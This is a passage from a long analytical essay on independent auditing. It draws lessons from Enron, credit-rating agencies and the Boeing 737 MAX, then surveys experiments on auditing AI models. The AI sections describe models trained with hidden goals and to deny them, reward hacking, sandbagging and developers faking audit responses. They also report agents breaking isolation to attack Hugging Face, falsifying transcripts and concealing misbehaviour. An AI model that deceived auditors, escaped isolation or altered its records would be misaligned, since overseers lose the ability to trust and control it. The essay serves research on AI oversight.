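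### Enron and the overseer that followed

Enron, an American energy company that moved debts off its books through special partnerships, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and also worked for Enron as a consultant. According to FindLaw, Andersen's fees for a single year were $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting.

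Andersen had identified risks in Enron's reporting well before it told Congress that it had made an honest mistake. According to Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001), it described its treatment of one partnership as a professional judgement "that turned out to be wrong", which would make it a failure of competence. But the exhibits in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 107-511* include presentations from 1999 and 2000 in which Andersen listed "high priority" reporting risks for Enron's audit committee, the directors who oversaw its accounts. Fox News (2015) describes a meeting in February 2001 at which Andersen's accountants discussed the conflicts of interest of Enron's finance chief, who was earning money from one of Enron's partnerships. They estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept the client.

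This suggests that Andersen lacked independence more than access or skill, but does not prove it. Soon after the collapse, an accounting professor told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that there was too little information to say whether the fees had swayed Andersen's judgement. Still, Andersen was an outside auditor that knew something important about Enron, and its knowledge did not protect investors. An auditor is useful as a second store of knowledge only if it is willing to use what it knows against its client's wishes.

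Andersen did not last as a store of knowledge either. It gave up its US accounting licences in 2002 after a criminal conviction over its handling of the Enron audit. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, but by then other firms had bought most of its practices and it could not return as a viable business, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises, registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and disciplines auditors (SEC, 2026). The act also limited the other services that an auditor may sell to a client, but companies still chose and paid their auditors. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of forcing companies to change audit firms regularly, but Congress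 did not adopt this rule.

Some evidence suggests that inspecting auditors improves their work. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of audit systems in many fields, cites research in which auditors whom the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) could inspect did better work than those it could not, who were mostly foreign. It also cites research showing that inspections drove some poor auditors out of the market. Foreign auditors may differ in other ways, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment. Raji and colleagues still favour a similar board for AI.

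An overseer also has to retain experienced staff and keep enforcing its rules. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 actions against auditors by the PCAOB and SEC in 2025, down from 58 the year before. Most of the 2025 actions came before the PCAOB's chair resigned that July. The SEC appointed a new PCAOB chair and three new board members in January 2026, and *PCAOB chief auditor to depart* (Hagy, 2026) reported that the board's chief auditor would leave in July 2026 after 17 years. The drop in cases may reflect a change of policy rather than a loss of skill, but a board that replaces so many senior people in a year needs good records and a careful handover.

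### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit-rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that put together mortgage-backed securities usually chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's, one of the largest agencies, eventually downgraded 83 percent of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

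Research cited by Duflo and colleagues suggests that the source of a rating agency's income affected its ratings. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, securities that bundle many debts together, and found that the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team handling new business. Later downgrades were more likely where the two teams disagreed more. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies that issue debt and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business to lose.

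The rating agencies clearly lacked independence, and the one Griffin and Tang studied had some of the skill needed to produce a better rating. The agencies also lacked competence, because they underestimated how many mortgages could default at once. Better pay arrangements would not by themselves have corrected a faulty model of the housing market. A separate team with no clients to please might have been more willing to question it.

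In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required banks to pay them upfront. A bank could no longer avoid the fee by rejecting a rating it disliked, but it still chose which agency to ask.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work. Boeing certified the 737 MAX this way. The aircraft's new flight-control function, MCAS, could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and gave it more power over the aircraft. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

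The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators, reported in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it independently. Separate groups had each received only part of the information about MCAS, so it was hard for anyone to see what the whole system could do. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change to MCAS, but key certification engineers did not.

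The first failure was a lack of access, because the FAA's engineers could not question a design change they had not heard about. Independence was also weak, since Boeing paid the people who checked its work, and the panel saw signs of undue pressure on them. The FAA's competence is harder to judge. Its engineers might have spotted the danger if they had seen the full design, but delegation may weaken a regulator's skill over time because its engineers get less practice at the work they hand over.

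### Which features matter across fields

Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in finance, environmental protection, health, transport and other fields. They looked at how regulators decide what to audit, how independent the auditors are, what they may see, what training and standards they have, and what happens after they report.

Studies of auditor independence in other fields mostly agree with the Gujarat results. Car owners tend not to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Stations with more opportunities to sell them other services are more likely to pass a car that should fail. In one study of takeovers, however, the chance to sell other services did not reduce the quality of the auditors' independent expert reports. Raji and colleagues also cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence for paying auditors from a common pool, but the experiment tested the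 pool only together with the other three changes.

Every audit system in their survey gave the auditor some access to confidential information, and they called the lack of such access the most serious weakness in AI auditing. The survey dates from 2022, before any AI company had let outside evaluators work inside it, so the gap may have narrowed at some companies since. Who controls the access also matters. When PricewaterhouseCoopers audited working conditions at suppliers, managers screened some of the information and interviews beforehand, and the auditors missed several major violations. An AI company could similarly give an auditor thousands of documents but still choose which engineers she meets.

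The evidence that training improves work is clearer than the evidence that stricter licensing does. Food-safety inspectors who observed the same conditions disagreed 60 percent of the time about how to apply the health code. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. Better-trained teams also found more violations at suppliers. Studies of accountants, dentists and teachers gave mixed results on whether stricter licensing improves the work.

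The evidence is most divided on how long an auditor should stay with a client. In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But auditors also learn a client's systems over time, and that knowledge improves their audits. Sarbanes-Oxley partly addresses this by requiring the partner who leads the audit to be replaced, while letting the firm stay. In Mondaq's *PCAOB Releases Summary Of Audit Committee Chair Conversations Following Transitional Year*, audit committee chairs said a stable audit team was good for quality, though they may also find a familiar auditor more comfortable.

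Rotating a whole team at once would be wasteful for an audit body meant to preserve knowledge. The body could instead replace a few people each year, so that those who remain can teach the newcomers, and have someone with no history at the company review the team's conclusions.

Raji and colleagues say that their survey is selective and that the features may depend on one another. For example, access may matter only if the auditor is also independent. Their review is more useful as a list of likely weaknesses than as a guide to designing an audit system.

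### Auditors who rely on software

In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance, which describes what happens to professionals who use software to help them make judgements. In their account, an experienced person relies on the software only if the task is complex enough, she knows the software well, and its method fits her own way of reasoning. A novice relies on it anyway, because she can't do the task alone. Over time the expert may lose skills she no longer practises, while the novice never acquires them. Eventually, they argue, everyone in the office has only a novice's skill and can't do the work without the software.

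Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2018) reviewed the research on this theory in *How Much Automation Is Too Much?* The most relevant study, by Dowling, Leech and Moroney, compared auditors with similar experience. Those who had worked with highly restrictive software, which dictates how an audit proceeds, were less able to perform audit tasks themselves. In a later case study of one firm, Dowling and Leech found that junior auditors felt they knew much more with the software than they would have without it. Experienced reviewers found it frustrating because they had to sign off every minor document before turning to the highest-risk areas.

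The juniors' confidence may have been misplaced, since AccComp's accountants also felt in control until their program was gone. The danger is greater for an auditor in one respect, because her job is to notice what others have missed. Software can lead her through a list of known risks, but she needs her own judgement to notice that an important one is missing from the list.

Researchers have studied when people rely on software much more thoroughly than whether that reliance erodes their skill. Sutton and colleagues, two of whom devised the theory, call the evidence for its predicted patterns "preliminary" and say they understand little about how the loss happens. Firms that buy restrictive software may also train their staff differently, so training could account for differences in skill between firms. Shen and Tamkin's experiment on programmers makes the theory more plausible, but it did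 not follow them beyond a single session.

Better design may prevent some of the loss. For about 30 years, researchers added explanations to such systems to help users learn, with modest results at best. More recently, Arnold, Leech and colleagues matched the explanations to each user's level and grouped the information on screen as an expert would. Users then organised their knowledge more like experts. In another project, junior insolvency accountants worked through 12 re-enacted cases and came to understand better how such cases unfold. Audit bodies for AI could train new staff in the same way on their own past investigations, which would also keep the lessons of those investigations in use.

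The six largest British accounting firms use automated tools, including some that rely on AI, without formally measuring how they affect audit quality. The Financial Reporting Council, which regulates UK auditors, reported this in June 2025 after reviewing how the firms approve and monitor the tools. Without such measurements, a firm could not tell whether a tool had improved its audits, let alone whether its staff were losing skill.

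Official inspections have not found a decline in audit quality. CPAB (2026), Canada's regulator for auditors of public companies, found significant problems in 23 percent of the 120 audit files it inspected in 2025, compared with 34 percent in 2023. In the United States, *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) describes better results at the six largest firms, and *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026) reports improvement across a broader range of firms. These results are evidence against a rapid collapse in quality. But inspectors, like AccComp's managers, see only the finished work, so they can't tell what an auditor could do without the software.

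The overseers may soon face the same risk. Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities In First Open Meeting* (2026) reports that the PCAOB's new chair supports considering whether AI and automation could modernise its inspections. If inspectors and auditors used similar AI systems, they could miss the same errors. A regulator could guard against this by having people redo a random sample of the work without AI, as the engineers redid the readings in Gujarat.

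### How far the comparison holds for AI

Accountants have settled standards and mostly examine a year that is already over. AI auditors have no comparable agreement on how to show that a model is safe, and their findings may soon be out of date, as Brundage and colleagues warned. Settled standards would help, but they did not prevent Andersen's failures. Raji and colleagues also point out that very detailed standards can lead auditors to tick boxes instead of developing judgement for unusual cases.

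Rechecking would work for some parts of an AI audit. A second team could expose careless or invented results by repeating a safety test on an exact copy of the model. But the engineers in Gujarat were measuring something that everyone knew how to measure. If an AI test is a poor guide to danger, both teams will get the same misleading result.

Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, all able to do much the same work. Only a few organisations can assess a frontier AI company, and each would need time to learn how that company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it is expensive to learn a client's affairs. Central payment would be easier to adopt because it does not require many auditors, but someone would still have to set a fair fee. In Gujarat the researchers could base it on the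 regulator's price list for samples, but no such list exists for frontier AI audits. A fee that is too low would tempt auditors to skip work, as it did in Gujarat.

The Gujarat plants also cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. An honest report on an AI company may change little if nobody has the power to act on it, as GAO found when it warned NNSA about disused production lines.

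In some ways, auditing an AI system is more like certifying the 737 MAX than auditing company accounts. The FAA had to judge how a complicated new machine would behave, while the manufacturer had most of the knowledge and changed the design during the process. An AI auditor would need the company to report every significant change to a model or its safeguards, including changes made after approval. At least one person on the audit team would also have to see all the changes together, because several specialists might each approve their own part without noticing what the whole system could now do.

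## Experiments on what an auditor must be able to see

The FAA's engineers could not judge a change to MCAS that nobody had shown them, and an AI auditor may have the same difficulty if a company shows her only what its model writes. Researchers test how much an auditor needs to see by giving her certain tools and a model with a property they already know about, such as a hidden goal, and checking whether she finds it. They can't check a real audit this way, because nobody knows beforehand what the auditor should find.

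### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A large language model turns text into numbers and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. Researchers call the numbers a layer produces its activations. The model uses the last layer's activations to calculate a probability for every possible next word, then picks one.

An auditor with black-box access can question the model and read its replies. Grey-box access also lets her see some of the numbers used to produce a reply, typically the probabilities. White-box access also lets her see and change all the activations. Suppose she asks whether a model has information on how to make a certain poison, and the reply is "No". With black-box access, she sees only that word. With grey-box access, she might see that "Yes" had a probability of 40 percent. With white-box access, she can also search the activations for signs of the information,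 or change them and see whether the reply changes.

Writers draw the boundaries between levels of access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts access to some activations as grey-box, along with the right to train the model further on the auditor's own data. Its black-box category can include versions that customers never see, such as a model without safety training or with its filters switched off. Two auditors who both report "black-box access" may therefore have had quite different access to the model.

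Companies have reasons to limit what auditors can see. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out details of a model's design from its output probabilities alone, and activations could reveal more. Companies can manage much of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and giving the auditor a controlled connection. It is harder to prevent an evaluator who reviews several companies from unintentionally carrying tacit knowledge from one to another. Brundage and colleagues saw experience with many companies as an advantage of outside auditors, but it also gives each company a reason to keep them out.

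### The 2025 auditing game

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores in training without doing what its developers wanted. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed could use the model only through the kind of connection that customers have. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) contrasts it with a team that succeeded with access to the model's weights and training data.

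This game is weaker evidence for white-box access than people often suggest. The unsuccessful team lacked the training data as well as the weights, so the result does not show which of them mattered. A team that can search the training data may find the cause of a model's behaviour without examining its activations. There was also only one such team, and it might have failed for other reasons. However, in a second game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was also not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

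Games with human players are also hard to repeat. They need skilled auditors with time to spare, and a team that has learned the answer cannot replay the same game with different tools.

### AI agents that audit other models

Researchers at Anthropic got round this by having AI agents play instead, since an agent can start afresh as often as the researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes three such agents, which uncovered a model's hidden goal, built behavioural tests and found worrying behaviour. But the researchers had only a handful of models with planted faults, too few to show which tools an auditor needs.

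Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, therefore built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model subtly favoured Russia's interests when discussing policy, for example, and another gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. To plant each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on sample conversations that displayed it and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They also trained every model not to admit to its behaviour. They trained some to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and for others they also marked earlier confessions as wrong.

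The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if another AI model judged at least one of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
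| Having the model continue a raw text, with a second AI supplying varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's reply, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the second AI | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
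| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

An auditor could use the three best tools without seeing the model's internals, but needed more control than a chat window gives, such as the ability to write part of the model's reply. An auditor with an ordinary customer's access might not have been able to use them.

The five tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four points. The hardest models to audit had the stronger training and had learned from sample conversations. On these, the agent did worse with 9 of the 12 tools than with ordinary chat, and no tool improved its success rate by more than 2.1 points.

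In one case where the tools helped, the model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can name, the agent found features related to regulation and criticism of government, then asked about AI policy and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 15 runs when it wrote the opening words of the model's reply with the second AI's help. For the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, none of the tools that used internals helped. When the agent had that model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then checked whether the model treated such users differently.

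Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce good evidence without improving the agent's results, and they trace this to three kinds of error:

- The agent neglected useful tools. It never used raw-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could write the start of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway.
- It followed false leads. With altered activations, models often confessed to faults they did not have. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model themselves only about a third as often, and missed behaviours they would normally have found.
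- It failed to interpret what it saw. In a model that cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers, the sparse autoencoder showed features about programming contests. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for cheating.

A human novice might make any of these mistakes. They suggest that access helps an auditor little if they don't know what to ask, so a law that opened a company's models to inspection would achieve less with inexperienced inspectors. But Haiku 4.5 was far from the most capable model available in 2026, and a better agent might have used the same tools better.

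The success rates also come from a test that was easier than a real audit in one way. The agent knew that somebody had planted a behaviour, and its nine other guesses could be wrong without penalty. A real auditor has to consider that there may be nothing to find, and a false accusation could delay a product or ruin her credibility.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent at Anthropic correctly identified three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of the two harmless models included for comparison. The result is encouraging, but the test was easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Anthropic was also testing its own audit, on only five models.

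Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the kind of narrow training used to plant faults changes a small and readable part of a model's internals. A fault that develops gradually during ordinary training could be more spread out, so the tools that used internals might do worse on it than they did here. The effect on the prompting tools is hard to predict.

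### Access, data and computing power together

These tests varied the auditor's tools but not her data or computing power. Goyal and colleagues varied access, data and computing power together. In place of an auditor they used a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out one audit task. They measured access by how many of the model's layers the probe could read, data by how many queries or transcripts it could use, and computing power by the probe's size. They trained probes with each combination, 64 times over, on three tasks.

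One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a model approves 60 percent of men's loan applications and 50 percent of women's, the gap is 10 percentage points. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort cases into two classes) with gaps of various sizes. With all but the smallest probes, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Using a larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. That makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who can collect enough of them hardly needs to know how the model produced them.

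The next task was to catch a developer who answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. For example, a lender could answer a query about a rejected applicant with the result for a similar applicant whom the model had accepted. The researchers chose substitute responses with the opposite decision but a similar level of confidence, so that they would not stand out.

Each probe's score was its AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Probes given only the model's decision stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power they had. On average across all amounts of data and computing power, adding the model's raw score (the number behind its decision) raised AUROC by 0.08, the layer nearest the output by 0.06 and the layer nearest the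 input by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

Access was therefore essential, but these gains bring the average only to about 0.69, which is too low to prove that a developer cheated. That average includes probes trained on a single query per model, and results improved with more queries, up to about 100. The developer in this experiment also cheated in only one way, by passing on genuine activations from the wrong query. Goyal and colleagues think it would be harder to fake several layers convincingly than to fake one answer, but they did not test a developer who tried to.

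For the last task, the probe had to detect lies by four existing language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models classified simple statements as true or false, sometimes with a hidden instruction to deceive the user. A wrong answer given under that instruction counted as a lie if the model otherwise classified the statement correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

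The layer closest to the output added 0.13 to the AUROC on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an auditor who could see only that layer would have had nearly all the benefit of seeing six. A company might agree to this more readily than to full access. In the cheating task, however, the layer nearest the input also mattered, so an auditor with such limited access would have missed useful evidence.

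### A level curve and one trade-off

Goyal and colleagues summarise such results with level curves. A level curve joins combinations of resources that give an audit of the same quality, much as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If the curve runs from much data and little access to little data and much access, an auditor can use more of one to make up for less of the other. If it runs parallel to the data axis, more data does not improve the audit.

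The lie-detection results for Mistral, the smallest of the four models, give two points that lie on almost the same curve. With the largest probe, 3,000 transcripts and the model's word probabilities gave an average AUROC of 0.883. With one hidden layer as well, 180 transcripts gave 0.884. Access to that layer was therefore worth about 2,800 transcripts. A company that refused to show it could in principle make up for this by supplying nearly 17 times as many transcripts. The same exchange works out differently for the other models:

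| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 180 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.884 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.952 |
| Llama 70B | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.952 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.987 |

The hidden layer made up for even more missing data on Gemma, where 100 transcripts with it did almost as well as 3,000 without it. On Llama and Qwen, 3,000 transcripts could not make up for the missing layer at all. Even on Mistral, extra transcripts could replace the layer only up to a point. The probe reached 0.961 with the layer and all 3,000 transcripts, and no number of transcripts tested came near that without the layer.

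The exchange rate also depends on labelled transcripts, which real auditors rarely have. Every transcript in the experiment was labelled by whether the reply was a lie, which the researchers could tell by comparing it with the model's answer under neutral instructions. An auditor who gets 3,000 unlabelled transcripts from a company has to label them herself, and if she could already do that reliably, she would not need the probe.

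Computing power made little difference in the lie-detection task, where making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Auditors may still need substantial computing power, because the experiment tested only the effect of probe size, and even the largest probe was tiny. Extracting the activations took more, since running Llama alone required two graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Audits like the agent investigations described above also use computing power to question a model thousands of times, which this experiment did not cover.

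### Information and time

An auditor needs more than the model. Charnock and colleagues treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate aspects of access, and combine them into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of information | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Black-box, including versions without safeguards | The model's standing instructions; topics left out of its training data | At least 20 |
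| 2 | Grey-box, including probabilities and further training | How the company ran its own tests | At least 20 |
| 3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 |

Charnock and colleagues propose the first level for minor updates and the third for models whose release depends on the evaluation's result. These levels describe what an auditor can use, whereas the assurance levels of Brundage and colleagues describe how far others can rely on the auditor's conclusions. Charnock and colleagues based their levels on published practice, earlier research and discussions with experts, and did not test whether auditors at a higher level find more.

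The usefulness of one aspect of access depends on the others. An evaluator with only a week will get little from a thousand pages of internal test reports. She might get more from word probabilities, which can give a precise estimate from fewer samples. Even so, Charnock and colleagues write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, they say a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, is very hard to find from outside even with the full training data.

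Goyal and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that access, data and computing power can replace one another. Their own results suggest that this is only partly true. More data helps when an auditor has relevant but noisy evidence, as with the word probabilities on Mistral. It can't help when the evidence is missing, as in the cheating task, where the model's decision alone provided none. An auditor therefore needs some reason to think that a fault would show in the outputs before she accepts a million extra queries in place of activations. In the case of the backdoor, for example, a million queries may never include the trigger.

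None of these experiments tested access to the people who built the system, which Naur's compiler example suggests may matter most. The agents could not ask an engineer why a model had seen certain training data, and the probes did not use documents. Goyal and colleagues suggest adding documentation, logs and the length of the audit to their framework. Interviews would be harder to add, since the researchers would need a company's staff, or actors with a detailed script, to answer the auditor's questions. Until somebody does this, the experiments cannot inform a dispute over whether an auditor may speak to the engineers, though they can inform one over access to activations.

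### Whether the skill carries over to a new model

An audit body also has to examine the next generation of models, and evidence suggests its methods may carry over poorly. Goyal and colleagues tested their lie-detecting probes, without retraining them, on other kinds of lie, including models denying that they knew the answer to a dangerous question and models picking a wrong answer when the user stated a harmful purpose. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the wrong answers, it was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than guessing.

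For most combinations of model and lie, extra transcripts made this worse when the probe had access to hidden layers. The researchers suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of the instruction to lie, which are absent when a model lies for another reason. An auditor who practises on only one kind of planted fault could make the same mistake, becoming very good at finding only that kind.

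Methods may also fail when the fault stays the same but the model changes. The smaller probes, given only the text of the replies, scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so a regulator who set access rules after testing Gemma would have required too little access for Mistral. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that worked on models trained one way often failed on models trained another way, even though all the models in their main tests came from the same version of Llama. They advise testing a tool on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which kind future frontier models will resemble.

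These results concern probes and software agents. Human auditors may adapt better, since a person who understands why a tool worked can notice when the reason no longer applies. None of these studies followed a team from one generation of models to the next, or checked whether new members could do what departed colleagues had done. Researchers could test this by planting new faults in each generation and asking three groups to find them: the experienced team, newcomers it had trained, and newcomers who had only its notes. If the last group did as well as the others, an audit body could preserve most of its skill in writing. If it did much worse, the body would have to keep experienced people, or at least keep them long enough to train others.

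## The first outside investigations inside AI companies

Most of the auditors in those experiments were software, and none could question the people who had built the model. In 2026, human investigators read internal records and interviewed staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. They also published accounts of their working conditions, including what the companies withheld and where their own methods failed.

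### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the agents first misbehaved to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI began its own inquiry and brought in three outsiders.

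Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their findings and the terms on which they worked in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra are on METR's staff. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked under contract to METR.

On 29 July the three agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six were about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

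The agreement left out much that anyone trying to prevent another attack would want to know. The investigators were not to examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or whether its planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also restricted them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, though it has said publicly that agents were communicating without permission as early as May and went on breaking into its own systems after 13 July.

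The team first spent two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited them back for two more two-day visits in August, and these changed the report. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. When the team objected that this selection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a broader search. To test the new set, the investigators drew 100 of the agents' messages at random and checked whether the agent that wrote each one was in the set. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

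On the third visit, they also discovered that a term that kept appearing in the messages was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. They had thought it meant a phase of some joint project. Newcomers easily make mistakes like this, and an auditor who had left after two days would have published it. The team also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained, among other things, how OpenAI had put the data together.

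The team could not examine the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use the model either, so nobody could question it or reproduce its behaviour. The team could ask for data but not search OpenAI's systems directly. They evidently could not consult all of the data once they were off the premises, because they say that when they added a passage there about one of the orders, they could not confirm which agent had given it.

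OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the work. The team's private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the team paraphrased some of the others. The team states that OpenAI removed nothing else that mattered to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

The public version was still 91 pages long, while OpenAI's own report was 37, according to Fortune (2026). The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was not part of their job. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's word for what happened in the weeks the investigators did not cover.

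### Using AI to read the transcripts

Many of the team's roughly 1,300 transcripts were millions of tokens long. A three-million-token transcript would take a person about 150 hours to read at an ordinary speed. The team had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, and these agents often managed other agents. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the team could check only parts of it.

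About 5 percent of the agents involved in the July attack ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. METR (2026) had reported in June that Sol sometimes cheated and concealed misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed this and shared it, since a company that catches small deceptions may also catch large ones, but the attack weakens that reassurance.

Wijk and colleagues describe several errors by their AI analysts. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the team did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expected that they had missed other errors, and thought a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of them.

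Sol was also credulous, often adopting the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent trying to make a malicious change at Hugging Face had given the change a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had a second Sol agent review the case, it replied that the first might have made the behaviour sound too bad, because the other agents had approved it. But those agents were involved too, so their approval did not excuse the behaviour.

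The team also could not rule out that Sol had lied to them. They saw no sign of it, but were not confident they would have noticed. They worried, too, that reading transcripts full of agents helping one another might make Sol more inclined to side with the agents.

This is the clearest case so far of auditors depending on the kind of system they were auditing. They considered the work completely infeasible in the time available without AI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later comment that the AI analysis was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", and calls the result not exactly a complete study. That is fair, but some of the findings are more reliable than others. A simple search can count agents and messages, whereas claims about what the agents intended depend much more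 on Sol's interpretation.

The next team could reduce this risk by using a model from another developer, which would at least not have taken part in the incident. The team could also add transcripts whose contents they already know, much as researchers plant faults in models, and count how often the AI describes them correctly. This would give readers an error rate, though it wouldn't prove that the AI was honest about the other transcripts.

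More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained short passages that agents had falsified, apparently as experiments. The ones the team found were obvious, but the team might have missed better forgeries. Auditors of AI agents have to consider whether the agents have altered their own records, just as financial auditors have always had to consider whether a manager has altered the books.

### Four companies in one report

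Wijk and Cotra had already led one such investigation, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. METR published it in May as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The study examined whether agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Each also shared non-public information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how quickly the technology was improving. METR ran its own tests and wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public facts METR could use, but had no right to approve the public report as a whole. METR calls this an improvement on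 some earlier arrangements that required it to submit reports for approval.

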